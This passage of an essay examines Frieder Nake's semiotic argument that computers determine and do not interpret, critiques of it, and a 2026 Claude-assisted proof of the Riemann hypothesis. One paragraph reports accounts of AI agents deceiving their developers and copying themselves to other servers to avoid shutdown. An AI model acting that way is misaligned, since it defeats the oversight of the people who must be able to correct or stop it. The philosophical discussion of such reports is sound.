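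Nake moved toward practice of this kind. In 1988 he wrote a 150-page study of the ergonomics of office systems, which appeared in a series from North Rhine-Westphalia's labor ministry. In 1990 he and three colleagues proposed a project on the cooperative design of tools for cooperative work, and in 1993 he and Detlef Heinze reported on their experience of developing software cooperatively. This work is consistent with his position of 1980, because clerks can help design a better program and still have no say in whether their employer uses the time it saves to shorten the working day or to dismiss some of them.

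Nake also treated mechanization and design together in a 1994 article titled "Wir wissen es nicht, doch wir tun's" (we do not know it, but we do it). Marx had written almost the same sentence in *Capital* about people who exchange goods without realizing that they are equating their labor. Nake, writing in a journal for computer professionals, changed Marx's "they" to "we".

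## Whether a machine that does mental work thinks

Nake's altered line from Marx describes computer professionals who mechanize mental labor without knowing it. He also thought that many of them misunderstood what the resulting machines do. In 2001 he wrote that we cannot ascribe any intelligence to the computer, but that people can transfer single mental activities to it. The two statements seem to conflict, because if working out wages is a mental activity and a computer works out wages, the computer apparently does something mental.

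Whether this follows depends on what "the machine does mental work" means. It may mean only that the machine produces the result, such as a correct pay slip. It may mean that the machine executes a formal procedure that someone constructed as a substitute for the clerk's activity. Or it may mean that the machine performs the mental act itself and thinks, as the clerk might, of a packer who stayed late and is owed money. Nake holds that computers do the first two but not the third.

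He does not always distinguish between these. He told Amerika (2022), in *An Interview with Frieder Nake*, that computing is a mental and therefore an intelligent operation. Since computers compute, they would then have a little intelligence. This is consistent with the 2001 paper only if computing requires intelligence when a person does it but not when a machine executes the substitute.

### The folder on the screen

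Nake's argument that the machine performs no mental act rests on Peirce's theory of signs. He explains the theory with the picture of a folder on a computer screen. At first the picture is only colored light in a certain shape. Someone who learns to use the system connects it with a directory, a list of files in the computer. The light, which Peirce calls the representamen, then stands for the directory, which he calls the object. The third part of the sign is the interpretant, the meaning the pair has for somebody. The folder might mean to Nake that he has everything he needs for his essay, and to an editor looking over his shoulder that the essay is late.

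Suppose Nake opens the folder. For him, this begins an afternoon of writing. The computer receives a code, reads the list of files and displays it, as its program prescribes. Nake calls the person's part interpretation and the computer's part determination. To interpret is to choose among possible meanings, which people do by creating or selecting a context. Determination reduces this choice to finding the one meaning that a general scheme already provides. An algorithmic sign is interpreted and determined at the same time, so Nake gives it two interpretants, an intentional one for the person and a causal one for the computer.

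Some signs in programs have more than one meaning. In many programming languages, "+" adds numbers but joins text, so 2 + 3 gives 5, while "2" + "3" gives "23". Nake does not regard this as an exception, because the rules of the language settle in advance which meaning applies. The computer can't leave its only context, which is computability. He adds that we would be dissatisfied if it were otherwise. A payroll program, for example, should treat overtime the same way every week.

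In *Human–computer interaction viewed as pseudo-communication*, Nake and his Bremen colleague Susanne Grabowski (2001) grant that computers function as if they were thinking, but hold that computers will never think "in any comprehensive meaning" of the word. People are living creatures that evolved, with bodies and an inborn interest in staying alive, whereas computers are machines that people made.

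Nake argues that marks have no meaning of their own, and that someone has to give them one by choosing a context. A being chooses one context over another because something matters to it, and things matter only to living, embodied beings. A computer executes a computable function within a single fixed context, so it determines and does not interpret. Nake also follows Peirce in treating every thought as a sign, so a thing that cannot interpret signs cannot think.

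The argument depends most on its premise about life, which is also the premise with the least support. Nake and Grabowski call the difference between humans and computers insurmountable and trivial, refer to a book by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, and decline to enter the debate. Peirce's theory cannot provide the missing support, because it is a formal theory that, as Nake wrote in the other 2001 paper, supplies descriptions and no explanations.

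### Data, information and the fifth generation

Nake made an earlier version of the argument in the 1984 essay, using the words "data" and "information". Data are encoded and stored signs, reduced to their perceptible side. They become information when somebody interprets them. A clerk who types 52 into the payroll program may know that these were a packer's hours in the week before Christmas. In the program, 52 becomes the value of a variable and triggers the overtime rule because it exceeds 40. Nake wrote that data "mean" nothing more than this to a computer, and compared the interface to a place where a wide road becomes narrow. When the result appears on the screen, the clerk turns it back into information.

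Nake and Grabowski later divided the narrowing into three reductions, similar to Brödner's three steps from a practice to a program. They also added a third term, knowledge, for what signs mean to the people who act on them.

Nake relied mainly on this distinction in arguing against the American AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum, who had declared the machines of Japan's fifth generation project inevitable. Feigenbaum expected computers to become more important than the printed word and to give everyone knowledge of the highest quality, anywhere and at any time. His colleague Pamela McCorduck called knowledge the new wealth of nations. Nake objected that Feigenbaum had not explained how knowledge, wealth and labor would be related, or how this differed from the ordinary production of value. He also noticed that people had begun calling data banks "knowledge banks", perhaps because researchers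 hoped for money. In 2001, he and Grabowski called artificial intelligence a "non-issue" because a computer handles only data.

The complaint about "knowledge banks" has some merit, but it applies to libraries too. A printed book also contains only marks until somebody reads it, and few people mind when a librarian speaks of stored knowledge. The complaint also doesn't make artificial intelligence a non-issue, because even if a machine only turns data into other data, it matters a great deal which data it can produce. Nake and Grabowski partly concede this in a note, observing that AI research often led to good software despite its exaggerated claims.

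### Who is talking to whom

In 1984 Nake applied the same analysis to the phrase "human-machine communication". Spoken conversation originally required people to be together at the same time. Writing let them communicate across time, and the telephone across distance. The computer, he argued, splits up the participants themselves. The user faces a group of programmers who formulated questions beforehand and either stored the answers or specified how to compute them. They know nothing about the conversation in which the user calls up their work. They also planned it only in pieces, so as a whole it may take a course that none of them foresaw.

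A telephone passes on what people say, whereas a computer also changes the data it carries. This is why the computer, a means of communication, can look like a partner. Nake and Grabowski call the exchange with it pseudo-communication. The exchange does look like communication, but a sign becomes a mere signal when it enters the machine and becomes a sign again only when somebody reads the output.

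Nake cared about the wording because he thought it concealed who was acting. Some of his colleagues wrote of a "symbiosis" between human and machine, others of a "symbiotic tool", or of a partner that forms a model of its user. Suppose an employer decides against wage advances and a programmer puts that decision into the program. A clerk who then cannot enter an advance for a packer says that the computer won't allow it. If she blames the machine, she has nobody to argue with. Nake called "human-machine communication" a "helpless formula for a deeply social process". He wrote that a science that changes work so drastically and tolerates such language helps to veil the changes, intentionally or not. He would accept the phrase "human-machine communication" from someone who understood the computer as a new medium between people.

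This criticism does not depend on the premise about life, because even if the payroll computer could think, the employer would still have decided against advances. It is also the part of Nake's argument closest to his account of labor, since an employer can shift responsibility onto a clever machine at least as easily as onto a stupid one.

### What Nake has said more recently

Nake has kept to his position in interviews. In 2022, he called artificial intelligence "a specific case of computability" and said that intelligence is more than that. He told Amerika that computers cannot interpret at all, and that he feels insulted when people connect the brain with the computer, because the brain is wholly bound up with life, which the machine lacks. He thought people make this connection because computers operate on signs, though only on their form, and this constantly tempts people to speculate.

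In *Frieder Nake on “Machinic” Miracles*, Bauman (2024) asked Nake how the cybernetics he had studied related to art made with neural networks. Nake talked about the history of the concepts and about Noam Chomsky's grammar, but did not assess the networks. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that he was not familiar with the software behind current gallery shows.

Nake's latest statement on the question is from September 2025, at the opening of an exhibition in Berlin. He said that a machine will never achieve anything comparable to human intuition, which is possible only in living organisms, as recorded in DAM's *Think the Image, Don't Make it!*. This repeats his 2001 premise, with "intuition" in place of "interpretation". He does not discuss language models in any of the three interviews.

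### Does thinking need a living body?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to find out which is which. Philosophers later developed a related idea into functionalism, a theory of mind which holds that a state is a belief or a pain because of the role it plays between a being's perceptions, its other mental states and its behavior. According to this theory, it does not matter what the being is made of as long as something fills that role.

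Nake and Grabowski allow that humans and computers are similar "in function at best". A functionalist would answer that function is all there is to compare. Examining the machine more closely would not settle the dispute, because both sides can agree on everything it does. Nake needs a reason why a body should make a difference. A plausible one is that bread means something to a hungry animal because the animal will die without food, while nothing comparable happens to a payroll program that receives no data. A functionalist can reply that a machine that pursued goals and protected its power supply would have interests too. The disagreement is therefore about whether interests require a metabolism or only a certain organization.

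The other premise, that the computer has only one fixed context, was more convincing when programmers wrote out every rule. Peter Brödner (2023) defends it for language models in *»Künstliche Intelligenz«*. He compares GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, to a function f(x), which always yields the same value for the same x, however complicated f is. In his view, calculating which words are likely to come next strips them of their meaning. He illustrates this with a much simpler model, which represents each word by one fixed list of numbers.

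In GPT itself, later layers recalculate these numbers using the surrounding words. GPT continues a text differently when "bank" follows "river" than when it follows "loan", and no programmer wrote a rule for this. The x in Brödner's function is the whole preceding text, so a fixed f can still treat the same word differently in different contexts. Computability therefore does not show that a machine can give each sign only one meaning. Nake would still be interpreting his folder even if physical laws fixed every event in his brain, so the argument has to rest on life and interests instead.

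The semiotician Winfried Nöth shows that Peirce's work offers only doubtful support here. In *Sign machines in the framework of Semiotics Unbounded* (2008), he starts from Peirce's doctrine that mind and matter are continuous, and asks to what degree a machine takes part in sign processes. He agrees that computers replace intellectual work if this includes copying, correcting errors and translating unambiguous sentences. But if "intellectual work" means work that requires thinking, philosophers who deny that computers think will object.

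Nöth does make a distinction similar to Nake's. Peirce distinguished final causes, such as purposes and ideas, from efficient causes, which merely trigger the next event. When a defective computer launches a missile and kills people, the defect is an efficient cause, and nobody calls the machine guilty, because it had no purpose. Nöth limits this to computers "without intentions", which leaves open whether a computer could have them. But Peirce also counted brain cells among the efficient causes. He joked that his ability to discuss things was located as much in his inkstand as in a lobe of his brain, since he could not go on without either. If a computer cannot think because its parts only trigger one another, the same reasoning would rule out the brain. Nake's contrast between the living brain and the dead machine therefore needs a basis other than Peirce.

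Schubert (2026), who is politically close to Nake, poses a more hostile challenge. In *Kritische Theorie und künstliche Intelligenz*, he criticizes fellow critical theorists for looking down on AI. He finds that they keep repeating the same objections, that AI has no consciousness, life or intentions and only processes data mechanically. He traces these objections to René Descartes, who held that an automaton blindly follows its rules because it has neither will nor intellect. Descartes also predicted that no machine would ever arrange words to give sensible answers to whatever people said to it, which current models routinely do.

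The charge fits Nake only in part. Descartes considered animals automata, but a dog has the body and the interest in staying alive that Nake requires. Nake also never predicted that computers would be unable to hold a conversation. But Schubert's own view of intelligence is a problem for Nake. Following Hegel, Schubert regards intelligence as a social achievement that depends heavily on habit and practice, so acquiring abilities by repetition does not count against a machine. He locates artificial intelligence in the whole system of people and machines. In 1984 Nake also saw a social process there, but he attributed all the intelligence to the people.

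Schubert also cites reports that AI agents have deceived their developers or copied themselves to other servers when they expected a shutdown. This behavior looks like the interest in staying alive that Nake and Grabowski thought machines lacked. It is weak evidence for such an interest, because an agent with any goal has a reason to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from reaching that goal. But it does show that the behavior can occur without a living body, so anyone who still denies that machines have the interest can no longer cite a lack of such behavior as evidence.

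### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. This conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers had been open since 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own computer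 checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

This is a hard case for the 1984 claim that programmers lay down the answers. Nobody could have stored this answer, because nobody had it. One can still say that an algorithm determined it, since Claude's output results from computation, but that statement is less informative here than it was for the payroll program or the quadratic equation, whose programmer knew the method even if he had never seen the particular numbers. Nake's own drawings are similar to those earlier examples. One from May 1965 contains a sudden spike that he had not planned and that, in his view, defines the whole picture. He could explain afterwards that the program had been unable to interpolate between two points in the usual way. Claude's developers specified how to train the model, but their instructions included no method for proving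 the hypothesis.

Nake is therefore wrong about such a system when he says that the programmer alone fixes in advance what data mean inside the computer. His more cautious claim of 2001, that the machine stays within what is computable, still holds.

The case also complicates the idea of a formalized substitute. Checking a proof in Lean is determination in Nake's sense. If one line states A and another states that A implies B, the checker accepts B. This requires no understanding of prime numbers, and logicians had formalized this part of a mathematician's work long before. But nobody had described in rules how to find the proof. With Alpöge's guidance, a machine has now produced it, although people never wrote a formalized substitute for that work.

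Whether Claude performed the mental act depends on what the act requires. If intuition is the ability to pick a promising path before one can justify it, Alpöge supplied some of it, since he guided the approach. But Claude outpaced him near the end, which suggests that it had something comparable and counts against Nake's remark of September 2025. If intuition must include a feeling of insight, the proof cannot show whether Claude had it, since the proof would read the same either way.

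Brödner had chosen mathematics as his example of what calculation cannot do. In *›Informatik‹ – eine Wissenschaft auf Abwegen* (Brödner 2022), he argues that intuition, comprehension and judgment go beyond calculation, and cites Kurt Gödel's incompleteness proof of 1931. Gödel found a way to express statements about a formal system as formulas within that system, which let him construct a formula stating that it cannot itself be proved, and recognize it as true. In the same essay, Brödner calls Turing's test senseless because it relies on inferring a machine's inner workings from its outward behavior. But he makes the same kind of inference when he concludes from Gödel's proof that Gödel did more than calculate. If a proof is good evidence of thinking in Gödel's case, it is at least some evidence in Claude's, and Brödner can reject it there only if he has another reason to be sure about Gödel.

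Brödner also compared successful AI programs to an excavator, which is far stronger than a person but only at certain movements. He thought developers could adapt a program built for one task to another only with great effort. That described the Go programs of the time well, but it fits Claude less well, since Claude can write both letters and computer programs.

The proof does not change Nake's premise about interests. Mathematicians had wanted to know for more than a century and a half whether the hypothesis was true, but nothing in the proof indicates that the answer mattered to Claude. Lean also cannot establish that the formal statement at the end matches what Bernhard Riemann meant in 1859, so somebody has to read and compare the two.

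Nake's description of broken communication also fits this case, although he did not apply it here. In his terms, Claude connected Alpöge with the people who trained it and, through the texts they used, with generations of mathematicians, most of whom never heard of him. These mathematicians wrote many of the pieces without planning the whole, much like the programmers of 1984. A headline that credits only the machine leaves them out.
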